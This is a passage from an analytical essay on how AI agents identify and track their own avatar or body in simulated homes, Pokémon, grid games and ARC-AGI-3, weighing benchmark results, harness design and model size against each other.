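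A system that reaches for the reflections of blocks will probably also misinterpret its own reflection, so it could fail a self-recognition benchmark because it doesn't understand mirrors rather than because it can't recognise itself. Testing whether the same system can use a mirror to find an ordinary hidden object would help to separate these two causes.

### When an agent loses track of its own body

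An agent can know which body it controls without knowing where that body is. In *HumanCLAW*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models a simulated human body in 41 furnished houses. The prompt states that the model controls a blue humanoid robot and sees through the robot's camera. The model has to find an object such as a couch, walk up to it and, in about half of the 1,218 episodes, sit on it.

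Every half second, the model chooses one basic skill, such as walking, turning, sitting or stopping, and a number that sets how far or how high. A separate program turns these into smooth body movement. In the simulator, walls can block the body and the body can knock things over, but it never loses its balance. A failure is therefore more likely to come from the model's choices than from clumsy motor control.

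The best model, Gemini 3.1, found the target in 65% of episodes and reached it and stopped in 42%. It sat on the target in 17% of the episodes that required sitting. The nine models saw and acknowledged the target in a total of 5,473 episodes, but in 3,706 of these (68%) they failed to get within 20 centimetres of it and stop. Li and colleagues used fixed rules to assign one cause to each failure.

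| What went wrong after the model found the target | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| It stopped and declared that it had arrived while still too far away | 30% |
| It arrived but didn't realise this and kept going | 20% |
| It lost sight of the target, or found it too late | 17% |
| It was stuck against an obstacle and kept trying to walk forward | 14% |
| It moved freely but never closed in on the target | 10% |
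| It claimed to see a target that had left its view | 9% |

In the first, second and fourth rows, which make up nearly two thirds of the failures, the model misjudged where its body was or whether it was moving. The exact shares depend partly on the order of the rules, because each failure gets the first label that fits.

The strict 20-centimetre limit explains only some of these failures. When Li and colleagues relaxed it to one metre, Gemini 3.1's success rate rose from 42% to 53%, but GPT-5.5's rose only from 14% to 16%. GPT-5.5 had come within 20 centimetres of the target in 28% of episodes, but stopped there in about half of them.

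Sitting down requires finer judgement. The model correctly stopped at a seat it was supposed to sit on in 726 episodes, but failed to sit there in 513 of them. In 58% of those failures it sat down on empty air, and in another 14% it landed on the floor or the wrong piece of furniture.

All of these are failures of self-localization. The model has only one body to move, the prompt describes it, and the camera is attached to it, so there is no other body to confuse it with. Exact coordinates for its body and the couch would show the HumanCLAW model that it was still two metres away. Coordinates would not help a player who had mistaken another red square for its own, because that player already knows where every square is.

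The collision results are more relevant to self-identification. The models' legs and feet hit something in 28% to 45% of steps, and their arms and hands in 20% to 35%. Li and colleagues suggest that a model can't tell which pixels in its view are its own limbs. If so, the models lack the ability to tell the body from its surroundings, which Nico learned to do for its arm. But the collisions don't establish this, because a model could recognise its foot and still misjudge the distance to a table leg, or its foot could be out of view.

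The models can also judge their position to some extent, but they don't do so consistently. HumanCLAW includes a verifier, which checks a proposed action against the current image with a short, specific question, such as whether the body has reached the target. Li and colleagues added the verifier because a model's spatial judgement gets worse as its history grows, and it may then report that it has reached something that is still far away. In a trial of 100 episodes with Gemma 4 31B, removing the verifier cut the rate of reaching the target and stopping from 27% to 2%.

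The models in HumanCLAW walk into obstacles and sit down where there is no seat. They receive images and text but, unlike a person, have no sense of touch or posture, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may be this missing input rather than a missing ability. They could test this by repeating the episodes with a line of text that reports each collision and the position of the body's joints. If the models then stopped making these mistakes, they would have lacked only the information.

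## Language and vision models that lose track of their own character in games

A language model that plays a video game usually receives a still picture or a grid of text characters, chooses some button presses, then receives another picture or grid. Like the models in HumanCLAW, it can't feel its character move or hit a wall, and has to infer both from changes on the screen.

### One turn of play

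Hu (2026) published a simple harness for Pokémon FireRed in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. On each turn, the model receives a screenshot and its own notes, which it can rewrite. It is instructed to identify its character, the other people, the walls and the doors, briefly state what it sees and what it intends, and press one to five buttons. Every 20 turns, the harness replaces the whole conversation, including the screenshots, with a summary that the model writes.

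A model can fail to identify itself as soon as it describes the screen, because it has to recognise one small figure as its own character. In Pokémon this is fairly easy for anyone who knows the game, since the player's character stays in the middle of the screen while the landscape scrolls past. A model that overlooks this may mistake its character for a bystander. Models can also fail at self-localization by picking the right figure but misjudging which tile it stands on.

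A model should be able to discover such mistakes by acting, but this is harder when it sees only still pictures. According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Claude receives no sensory input between screenshots, so it can't see its character walking or hear it bump into a tree. If the model presses "up" five times and finds itself only two tiles further on, a wall may have stopped it or the game may have missed some presses. Other characters may also have moved between screenshots. Scrolling adds to the confusion. When the character walks up, it stays in place on the screen while everything else shifts down, so a model that looks for the figure that moves when it presses a key will overlook its own character.

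The turn ends with the note, which can carry a mistake into later turns.

### How a note preserves a mistake

*Where It Breaks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pac-Man agent that built its map of the maze from screenshots. One reading of Pac-Man's position was off by one cell and placed him in a cell that the map correctly showed as wall. Pac-Man can't stand inside a wall, so the software that updated the map changed the cell to floor. The next reading was correct, but the cell stayed marked as floor, and the agent could later plan a route through it.

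The update would have been sensible if the position had been right, because an agent's presence in a cell is good evidence that the cell is open. Instead, the mistake about the avatar's position led to a mistake about the maze, and correcting the position didn't fix the second mistake. Wang and colleagues recommend storing walls separately from estimates of where the moving figures are. They report only this case and don't establish how often such errors happen or whether this one made the agent lose the game.

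A mistake can do more lasting damage when a model writes it in its notes. In an early run of Hu's harness, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" and relied on this note rather than the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run. Hu then added an instruction to treat notes as past guesses to be retested.

A note is risky partly because the model rereads it every turn. In the earlier example of eight squares, one match between a key press and a square's movement multiplies that square's weight by 3.6. An agent that noted a chance match and counted the note as new evidence on each of ten turns would multiply the weight by about 366,000. An agent could avoid this by recording what it pressed and what moved, not just its conclusion, so that it can recalculate the weight.

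### An avatar that changes its symbol

A model can lose track of its avatar even in a text grid, where it doesn't have to interpret a picture. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 118 small arcade-style games drawn with text characters. The standard prompt contains the rules, the meaning of each symbol, the available actions, the current grid and the avatar's position, but nothing about earlier turns. The model therefore doesn't have to find its avatar by acting, and it couldn't, because it never sees what its last action changed.

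OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all 118 games and won about 10% of its attempts. Nine models then played six of the games. The strongest overall, Gemini 3 Flash, won 96% of its attempts at Escape and 80% at Aliens, but no language model ever won Boulderdash.

The paper sorts the models' mistakes into three groups. The first is spatial errors, such as confusing rows with columns or treating distant objects as neighbours. The second is actions that don't suit the situation, such as standing still when there is a key to fetch. The third, which the paper calls "symbolic identity confusion", concerns the avatar. In many of the games, an avatar that picks up a key changes from a symbol called "nokey" to one called "withkey". Some models, such as Gemini Pro, treated "withkey" as a new, unrelated entity, and often responded as if the avatar had disappeared or could not act.

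This is a failure of self-identification, since the model is given the whole grid but doesn't identify one of the objects on it as itself. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' reasoning, because the prompt included both the rule for the change and the new symbol's meaning, and o3-mini handled the same information correctly. A person would see the same figure now holding a key, whereas the model receives the symbol "withkey" with no memory of the previous turn and has to infer from the rules that this is its avatar. The paper doesn't report how often models made this mistake.

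It does give figures for getting stuck. The longest run of "wall-bumping" averaged 137 steps in games that models lost and 14 in games they won. But the analysis counted every step on which the avatar's position didn't change, so doing nothing or firing a weapon would also have counted as "bumping". Lost games also tended to last longer, which left more time for a long run. Bumping made up 62% of all steps in lost games and 46% in won games, a much smaller difference.

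These figures are weak evidence about self-identification, because the prompt told the models where their avatar was. In the paper's example, a model keeps walking into a wall that separates it from a key. It seems to identify its goal and its avatar correctly, but can't plan a route around the wall.

### The Pokémon runs of 2025

In 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic ran a public stream of Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. According to Hu, Claude took roughly 35,000 actions to get near the third of the game's eight gyms. Viewers reported that it often mistook its own character for a non-player character, which the game controls. By December 2025, viewers no longer saw this mistake in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, although it still got stuck for days at a time. These observations are informal and nobody counted the errors, but they suggest that a model can learn to recognise its character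 well before it learns to navigate the game.

*Research Notes* (2025) recounts how an anonymous builder adapted a basic version of Hershey's harness and ran three models on it. In the opening bedroom, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and usually o3 walked straight to the bed or a plant, stating confidently that the stairs were there. They typically wandered for another 50 to 70 actions before reaching the stairs more or less by accident. Later, o3 misjudged the Poké Balls in a laboratory as being two tiles to the left of their true position, and it repeated this error for hundreds of actions although the screen showed otherwise.

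The models were also unsure which town they were in. The harness gave them a line of text naming their location, and without it they freely invented a location. Even with it, they often argued that the text must be wrong. The builder stopped this only by warning them sternly that the location came directly from the game's memory.

*VideoGameBench* (2025) describes a different kind of false belief. In *The Legend of Zelda*, GPT-4o had to talk to a man before leaving a room. It walked near him and kept believing that it was interacting with him, although no dialogue appeared, then tried to leave as if they had talked.

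Only some of these mistakes concern the avatar, and fewer still concern which entity it is.

| Mistake | What the model or program has wrong |
|---|---|
| Claude takes its own character for a non-player character | Which entity it is |
| Gemini Pro treats its avatar as something new once it has a key | Which entity it is |
| The Pac-Man agent's position is off by one cell | Where it is |
| A model invents the town it is in | Where it is |
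| o3 looks for the Poké Balls two tiles too far left | Where something else is |
| GPT-4o believes it is talking to a man | What its action did |
| A model keeps walking into the wall between it and a key | How to reach its goal |

Only the first two are failures of self-identification, and neither has a measured rate. The others can look much the same to an observer, who sees a character wandering about or pushing against a wall. The observer usually needs the model's own description of the scene to tell them apart.

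### Harnesses that supply the position

A harness can prevent many of these mistakes by reading the player's coordinates and current map number from the game's memory and adding them to the prompt as a line such as "You are at (5, 8)". Because the game stores the player's record separately from those of other characters, this identifies which figure the model controls and where it is. A model that plays well with this line has been told which character is its own, much like a model that has read "You are denoted by the letter 'A'".

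*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its models, describes a harness of this kind for Pokémon Blue. The harness overlaid information from the game's memory on part of the screenshot. It also kept a map that automatically recorded the coordinates of every tile the model had explored and how many times the model had visited it. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game with this help.

Some visual aids identify the avatar indirectly by marking the other characters. The builder in *Research Notes* coloured impassable tiles red, walkable tiles cyan and non-player characters maroon. The colours were meant to help with navigation, but they also identify the player as the only unmarked character.

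Hu examined nine well-known open-source Pokémon harnesses and found that some described by their makers as using only the screen also put coordinates and a map number from the game's memory into every prompt. One never sent the model a screenshot. Only one gave the model just screenshots, and it kept no notes and stopped after 100 turns.

Builders add such help because models have trouble telling walls from open ground. This is reasonable if the aim is to finish the game, but it makes scores hard to attribute to the model. Wang and colleagues kept their trained Pac-Man model unchanged and improved only the harness's rules for checking and following routes, using positions from the game engine. With three extra lives, completed games rose from 40 to 62 out of 64.

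Knowing the avatar's position isn't always enough, either. Another version of the Pac-Man agent had the player's position right in each of 431 recorded moments. In 292 of them, the safety check still rejected every move it tested, largely because it lacked the headings of some ghosts. When the researchers supplied the true headings, that number fell to 92.

### Playing from screenshots alone

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed using only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information from the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with additional tools. Anthropic included a time-lapse video of the playthrough in the announcement but didn't describe the harness in detail or report how many steps the model took.

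Hu tested the claim with the harness described above, on a Chinese fan translation of the game. Fable 5 won the first gym badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and was still making progress when the run ended at 2,000 turns. When its character couldn't climb a ledge, it walked along the ledge until it found a gap, then noted that ledges can only be crossed downwards.

Fable 5 must have identified its character correctly most of the time, because it crossed a forest maze and won a gym battle, which a player can't do while steering the wrong figure. But several things made the character much easier to identify. The prompt specified that Fable 5 had a character, the camera kept that character in the centre, and the game is one of the most thoroughly documented.

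The model clearly remembered the game. On turn 78, it wrote in its notes that it would have to fetch "Oak's Parcel", an item that the game first mentioned 141 turns later, even though the prompt told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon. Hu then tried Fable 5 with the same harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, where it failed to get past one early route in 763 turns and three attempts. Hu thinks the model's far more detailed knowledge of FireRed's story explains the difference. That is plausible, but the route itself may simply have been harder, and one run of FireRed and a few short attempts at Crystal are too few to tell.

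Fable 5 apparently knew which figure it was moving in Crystal, so its failure there appears to have had another cause. It understood that ledges work in one direction, tested the gaps along them one by one and wrote down which had failed. Memory probably helped it more with where to go than with finding its character. But it could also have remembered what the player's character looks like, and the run doesn't show whether it found the character that way or by seeing which figure responded to the buttons. A stricter test would keep the camera still and make several bystanders look the same as the player's character.

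Other models can now play from screenshots too. In *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue, a famous game with a familiar hero. The fastest, Opus 5, took 160,021 frames of game time, compared with a human record of about 40,435. A fourth model, Kimi K3, stalled soon after the start.

### Losing an object after someone has pointed it out

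A model that fails to steer its character in a game may never have known which character was its own, or it may have known and then lost track. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) tested only tracking. The models watched videos of about 12 seconds in which three identical cups or cards swapped places five times. Each video showed at the start which cup hid the ball or which card was the queen, and the model only had to say where that cup or card ended up. The model controlled none of the objects, so it couldn't be confused about which one was itself.

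All the existing models did about as well as guessing, which would be right one time in three. Gemini 3 Pro was right 34% of the time. Most models were almost perfect when nothing moved, but their accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap. Even with only two objects, they did no better than chance. These models date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

An older test hid this weakness because many of its cup-game videos used transparent or distinctive cups. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the full set of videos, but 31% on those with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap. Similarly, a model that recognises its character by a red hat may seem to be following the character when it is finding it again in each picture.

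Liu and Lee used just 300 text examples to train Molmo2, an open model that could already track objects in video, to list the target's coordinates every half second before answering. Its accuracy rose from near chance to 91%. Writing out steps wasn't enough by itself, since Gemini 3 Pro also listed the swaps but often included ones that hadn't happened. Liu and Lee also prove that, under a widely held conjecture, models of this type can't solve the general problem with five or more objects unless they write out intermediate steps. The proof doesn't cover three objects, so it can't by itself explain the failures in the experiment.

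Some tracking problems have no solution from the pictures alone. To make sure that theirs did, Liu and Lee required that

2d < Δ

where *d* is the furthest any object moves between two frames and Δ is the smallest distance between two objects. Otherwise, an object could land closer to its neighbour's old position than to its own. In a game where identical squares each move up to one cell per turn, *d* is 1, so the squares have to stay at least three cells apart. A Pokémon player who takes five steps between screenshots would need lookalikes to stay at least eleven tiles away.

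An agent can track an object more reliably when it controls that object, because it knows which key it pressed. If two identical squares are side by side and the agent presses left, it can predict where its own square should be in the next picture. If it loses its square, it can press another key to find it again. If the agent starts with the wrong square, better tracking won't correct the mistake, because it only helps the agent follow that square more accurately.

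An experiment could separate the ability to identify an avatar from the ability to follow it by using two versions of the game with the red squares. In the first, the model is told at the start which square it controls, and in the second it has to find out. A model that fails only in the second version can follow its avatar but can't identify it. A model that fails in both may have trouble with tracking, planning or reading the screen, so its failure in the second version would not show that it can't identify itself.

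## How the ability changes with model size, reasoning and training

In 2025, viewers watched Claude mistake its own Pokémon character for a bystander. A year later, a newer Claude steered that character through a forest using only screenshots. It's hard to say what caused the improvement because developers usually change several things at once. A newer model may be larger, meaning it has more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It may also write out more reasoning before it acts and have been trained on different tasks or by a different method. The most informative comparisons change one of these factors and hold the others fixed.

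### Naming one's own coordinates

*Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from the open Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model can answer directly or reason first, so the researchers could vary size and reasoning separately.

The researchers built three maze games with five levels each. For every level, they moved the avatar to a random empty tile ten times. Each time, they gave the model the grid as a table of words such as "wall", "floor" and "exit", and asked for its own coordinates and its next action. Each model answered 150 of these questions with reasoning and 150 without.

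The models did poorly overall, and the smallest failed entirely. Among the others, larger models gave exact answers more often, but the average distance from the true position stayed similar, so the larger models' wrong answers must have been further off. Reasoning brought answers closer to the true position at every size. It also clearly increased the number of exact answers from the 8-billion-parameter model, but had no consistent effect on that number across the four models.

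When the same models then played the games, reasoning made a very large difference. The table gives the share of games won, averaged over several ways of prompting.

| Parameters | Won without reasoning | Won with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 9% | 54% |
| 1.7 billion | 7% | 47% |
| 0.6 billion | 1% | 0% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model won more often with reasoning than the 8-billion-parameter model did without it. Reasoning didn't help the smallest model, and only 17% of its games with reasoning ended at all, whether in a win, a loss or a timeout. Reasoning was also slow. The largest model took about 76 seconds per step with reasoning and half a second without it.

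Models could evidently win without naming their coordinates correctly. Jiwatode and colleagues suggest that they navigate by what is next to them instead of tracking their exact position on the grid. A model could also know where it is but report it incorrectly. For example, if it numbered the rows from one when the test numbered them from zero, every position it reported would be wrong, but it could still reach the exit.

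This is mainly a test of self-localization, because each grid contains only one avatar. The second game comes closer to testing self-identification, because its table marks the avatar's cell with the word "nokey" and the model has to realise that this word refers to its own character. The models won the second game 24% of the time and the first game 33% of the time. But the second game also requires fetching a key, which could explain the whole difference.

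A model can have trouble with coordinates even after being told which symbol it is. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that knows it is the letter A in a text grid. In one episode, it walked around a block of lava and reached the goal in ten steps. In another, it moved up at the wrong point and ended the episode with a large penalty. The paper explains that the agent can't reliably convert a character's place in the text into a column number.

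Reasoning does not help in every grid task either. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026), which introduces a dataset of questions about positions and routes, reports that the "Thinking" versions of some newer models were considered for the study but did worse than the ordinary versions. The models' written reasoning often began with the right layout but stopped matching it as the instructions continued. If the two versions were also trained differently, this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than the Qwen3 one.

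### Reading a position from inside a model

A model may contain more information about its position than its answers show. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for that information inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. The model had to steer the letter A through mazes of up to 15 by 15 cells.

The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict some fact from a model's activations. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes a prompt. If a probe also predicts the fact correctly on new examples, the activations contain information about it, although the model may not use that information.

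The team recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. They combined these with the coordinates of one cell, and trained the probe to predict whether that cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the grid. Asking about every cell in turn produces a map:

map(x, y) = the type c with the highest P(c | activations, x, y)

The map was right for about 70% to 76% of cells, but the probe often marked several neighbouring cells as the agent's position. The cell it rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest grids, where two random cells would be about nine steps apart. The model therefore represented the position of the letter A fairly accurately.

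To examine the model's mistakes, the researchers then worked out the best moves at every step on both the real grid and the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The figure was 88% in grids with few walls and 37% in the densest mazes. The paper concludes that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid, and that the model was still pursuing its goal.

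That conclusion depends on how accurately the probe reads the model. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was usually right on the real grid (87% of the time in the smallest grids and 61% in the largest), so the probe had probably misread the model in those cases. Overall, the model's moves matched the real grid better than the decoded map, at about 87% compared with 82.5%. Some of the 57.9% may therefore be coincidence, because a map with random errors would make some bad moves look sensible. The figure also includes mistakes about the goal and the walls, so it doesn't measure how often the model was wrong about its own position.

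The map that probes decoded from GPT-OSS-20B's activations was 75% accurate before reasoning and 60% accurate afterwards, while the accuracy of a separate probe for the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. After reasoning, the activations seemed to contain less information about the layout and more about what to do next. Something similar could explain why Qwen3 models won far more games with reasoning even though they didn't consistently name their exact coordinates, but nobody has probed them in these games.

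The team also tested whether the activations affect the model's choices by copying in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. Copying a single layer's activations never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers at once always did. The information that guides the model's choice seems to be spread across many layers, and the probe results don't establish that the model acts on the particular activations the probes read.

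The prompt used the letter A to mark GPT-OSS-20B's current position, so the probe may have learned only to find that letter. An experimenter could test for self-identification by putting both A and B in the grid and changing only which letter the prompt assigns to the model. If the probe's "agent" label moved to the newly assigned letter, that would show that the activations distinguish the model's own figure from another figure on the grid.

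### GPT-4o, o4-mini and o3

*Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models* tested self-identification directly, in a grid where the model doesn't know at first which entity it controls. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without a separate stage of reasoning, found its entity efficiently and performed almost optimally. The ability was absent in o4-mini but present in o3, both of which reason before answering.

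The researchers conclude that reasoning can remove the ability and that more advanced training can restore it. One example they give is teaching a model to backtrack, which means abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point. This explanation fits the results, but a simpler one also fits them.

| Model | Reasons before answering | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | Full-size | Near-optimal |
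| o4-mini | Yes | Small | Ability lost |
| o3 | Yes | Full-size | Ability present |

The only model that failed, o4-mini, was also the only small one. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, but it describes its "mini" models as smaller. Small models can be much worse at reasoning about grids. On Snorkel AI's *Snorkel Spatial*, a benchmark of questions about a two-dimensional grid, o3 scored 77% and o3-mini 38%, while GPT-5 scored 74% and GPT-5-mini 45%. These questions don't test self-identification, and o3-mini is older than o4-mini, but the gaps are large enough to make size a serious alternative explanation for the failure.

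Testing GPT-4o-mini, a small model that answers directly, could help show whether size or reasoning causes the failure. If it also failed the task, size would probably be the cause. If it succeeded, the evidence that reasoning is the cause would be stronger. Even then, the claim about backtracking would be hard to test from outside OpenAI, which hasn't published how o3's training differed from o4-mini's.

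Reasoning could also hurt performance if it comes before the model has any evidence about which entity it is. A model that answers at once presses a key and gets its first evidence, whereas a model that reasons at length might settle on one of several identical candidates and plan a whole route for it. This is speculation, since the abstract doesn't describe o4-mini's mistakes.

Informal observations from early tests suggest that reasoning models neglect their own past actions, which a model must take into account to detect a contingency. Before settling on fully visible grids, the researchers studying GPT-OSS-20B tried grids partly hidden by fog. The model walked into walls and towards known dead ends. It almost always reasoned about the next step from its current position and almost never considered what it had already done. Telling it to reason harder didn't help. GPT-5.1 also focused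 on its current state, though it didn't try to walk into walls.

The researchers suspect that developers hadn't trained these models on similar problems, and that training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to mazes. If so, a model might need practice at acting and checking the result, in addition to more reasoning. The three larger Qwen3 models won far more games with reasoning than without it, so reasoning isn't generally harmful. But those games had only one possible avatar, so they didn't test choosing between candidates, the step at which o4-mini may have failed.

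### Games without instructions

Newer models have improved very quickly at *ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. Of its 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The standard prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how its replies will be used, but doesn't mention an avatar.

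On each turn, the model can use some combination of up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between turns, so everything that moves does so in response to the model's action, and the model can't use timing to find its avatar. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and their designers tried not to make them resemble existing games, so a model can't rely on remembering what its avatar looks like, as Claude Fable 5 could in Pokémon.

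A level's score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the agent's count, then for an agent slower than the baseline,

level score = (h / a)²

The baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time, so it includes the actions they used to work out the controls. If the baseline is 20 actions and an agent needs 25 because it used five more to find its avatar, the agent scores 64% on that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total.

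When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's spring review, reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. These low scores don't show that the models couldn't find their avatars, because a model that identified itself in every game but never completed a level would score zero.

### What the models got wrong in spring 2026

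The replays suggest that the models' main difficulty was using what they had noticed about their actions. In the most common failure, a model correctly saw what one action did but didn't work out how that effect fitted into the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth action that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip the container in paint. But it never worked out that it could copy the target pattern by turning the container and then dipping it.

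Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game in which the player carries a symbol around a map, as Breakout. This kind of mistake can lead a model to misidentify its avatar, because a player who expects Breakout will look for a paddle. ARC Prize doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 looked for one.

The third kind of failure is completing a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 did this in ka59, where it may also have mistaken a change of avatar for a teleport. In ar25, it understood mirrored movement by its fourth action and completed the first level. On the second level, it discovered that it could move the mirror's axis, but then began to imagine rules about punching holes.

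When the models failed, Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 tended to consider more ideas, including correct ones, without committing to any. In the earlier calculation with eight squares, Opus's error would be like letting one candidate's weight grow too fast, and GPT-5.5's would be like returning repeatedly to candidates that the evidence had already made unlikely.

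ARC Prize had coding agents compare the replays with written strategies, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official runs, so the descriptions of its thinking come from separate runs in a mode that encouraged it to explain itself. These descriptions may not match how it reasoned in the official runs, where it scored 0.43%.

### How much the harness remembers

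Scores rose sharply over the summer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

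| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

These runs use one model on one set of games, so they separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of size and training better than any comparison between models. The amount of reasoning mattered a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps, while a model that reasons a little may do its thinking in hidden reasoning, which the harness discards.

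OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued that GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to learn because the official harness discarded its reasoning after each action and cut off the oldest part of the conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead. That is about five times the official 7.8%, but OpenAI described a tripling, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

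An agent may also find it harder to identify itself if it loses its earlier reasoning. If it forgets why it pressed a key or what it expected to happen, it may have to repeat the test. The standard harness lets the model decide what to write down, so a low score with this harness can be due to poor notes as much as poor understanding.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

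### Astra's notes and what its score can show

Astra kept its notes in a compact code that it made up as it played. In the game wa30, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing. By then, Astra had settled on one object as the player and was updating that object's position in its notes.

In another game, s5i5, Astra had several parts to operate, and it didn't invent an avatar in its notes. The notes list the coloured mechanisms, their lengths, and the screen positions of the controls that extend, shorten or rotate them. One plan was to extend the colour 8 mechanism, shorten the colour 10 mechanism, and then shorten the colour 8 mechanism again.

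With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It can't have used many actions to find itself in these games. A year earlier, ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might solve such games only with much more exploration than people need.

The score is still indirect evidence about self-identification, because not all the games require it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes the first three games as examples of different types. In ls20, the player moves a single object around a map. In vc33, the player changes the volumes of several objects to match given heights. The third game, ft09, is a tile puzzle that ARC Prize classes as "non-agentic", and a player can complete it without finding an avatar.

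Even in a game with one avatar, the avatar may be easy to spot. If it is the only shape of its kind on the screen and it moves at the first key press, one action is enough to identify it. The games are meant to be hard because players have to combine several rules, and the published design does not call for identical candidates like the four red squares. A score for a whole game also depends on how well the player explores, infers the goal, remembers and plans.

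A program can also complete levels without representing an avatar. StochasticGoose, which won the preview competition in 2025, was a small neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen and tried those more often. It learned this contingency between actions and effects without having to work out whether any object was its own. In vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks with no result before it learned what was clickable. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%, but took 255,964 actions. Some of the preview games were easy to solve by random search, so this score isn't comparable with those from 2026.

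ARC Prize's recordings could provide more direct evidence. In games with one avatar, a researcher could count how many actions a model takes before it first names the right object in its notes, and how often it later switches to a wrong one. These counts would help show whether a model failed because it planned badly or because it mistook another object for its avatar.

### Small and large models in autumn 2026

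By November 2026, the strongest models scored at or near the maximum on this benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Better training probably explains much of the rise since March, but that training may have included practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with its two predecessors, where developers could generate many similar puzzles. To limit the effect, its designers made the private games differ from the public ones.

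Smaller models did much worse. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 2.8%, while the larger Sonnet 5.5, released nine days earlier, scored 72.4%. The gap was narrower on ARC Prize's older puzzles, in which a model sees a few examples and fills in a grid without taking any actions. Haiku scored 89% on the first set of these puzzles, and Sonnet scored 96.5%. On the second set, Haiku scored 61% and Sonnet scored 84%.

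Haiku therefore seems weakest when it has to act and learn from what happens, as o4-mini had to in the self-orienting task. The scoring exaggerates the difference, because a model that takes twice as many actions as people gets only a quarter of the credit for a level. Anthropic also doesn't publish the sizes of these models or how their training differed. Stronger models generally did better in the mirror test too, but those models also differed in more than size.

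## Computer-use agents and the windows, processes and accounts that are theirs

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agent causes every change it sees. A computer-use agent, which operates a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks or through typed commands, often can't assume this. Its user may be working on the same machine, other programs run in the background, and another copy of the agent may be editing the same files.

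On a computer, the agent also acts through several windows, processes and accounts at once rather than through a single avatar. It can correctly identify some of these as its own while being wrong about others.

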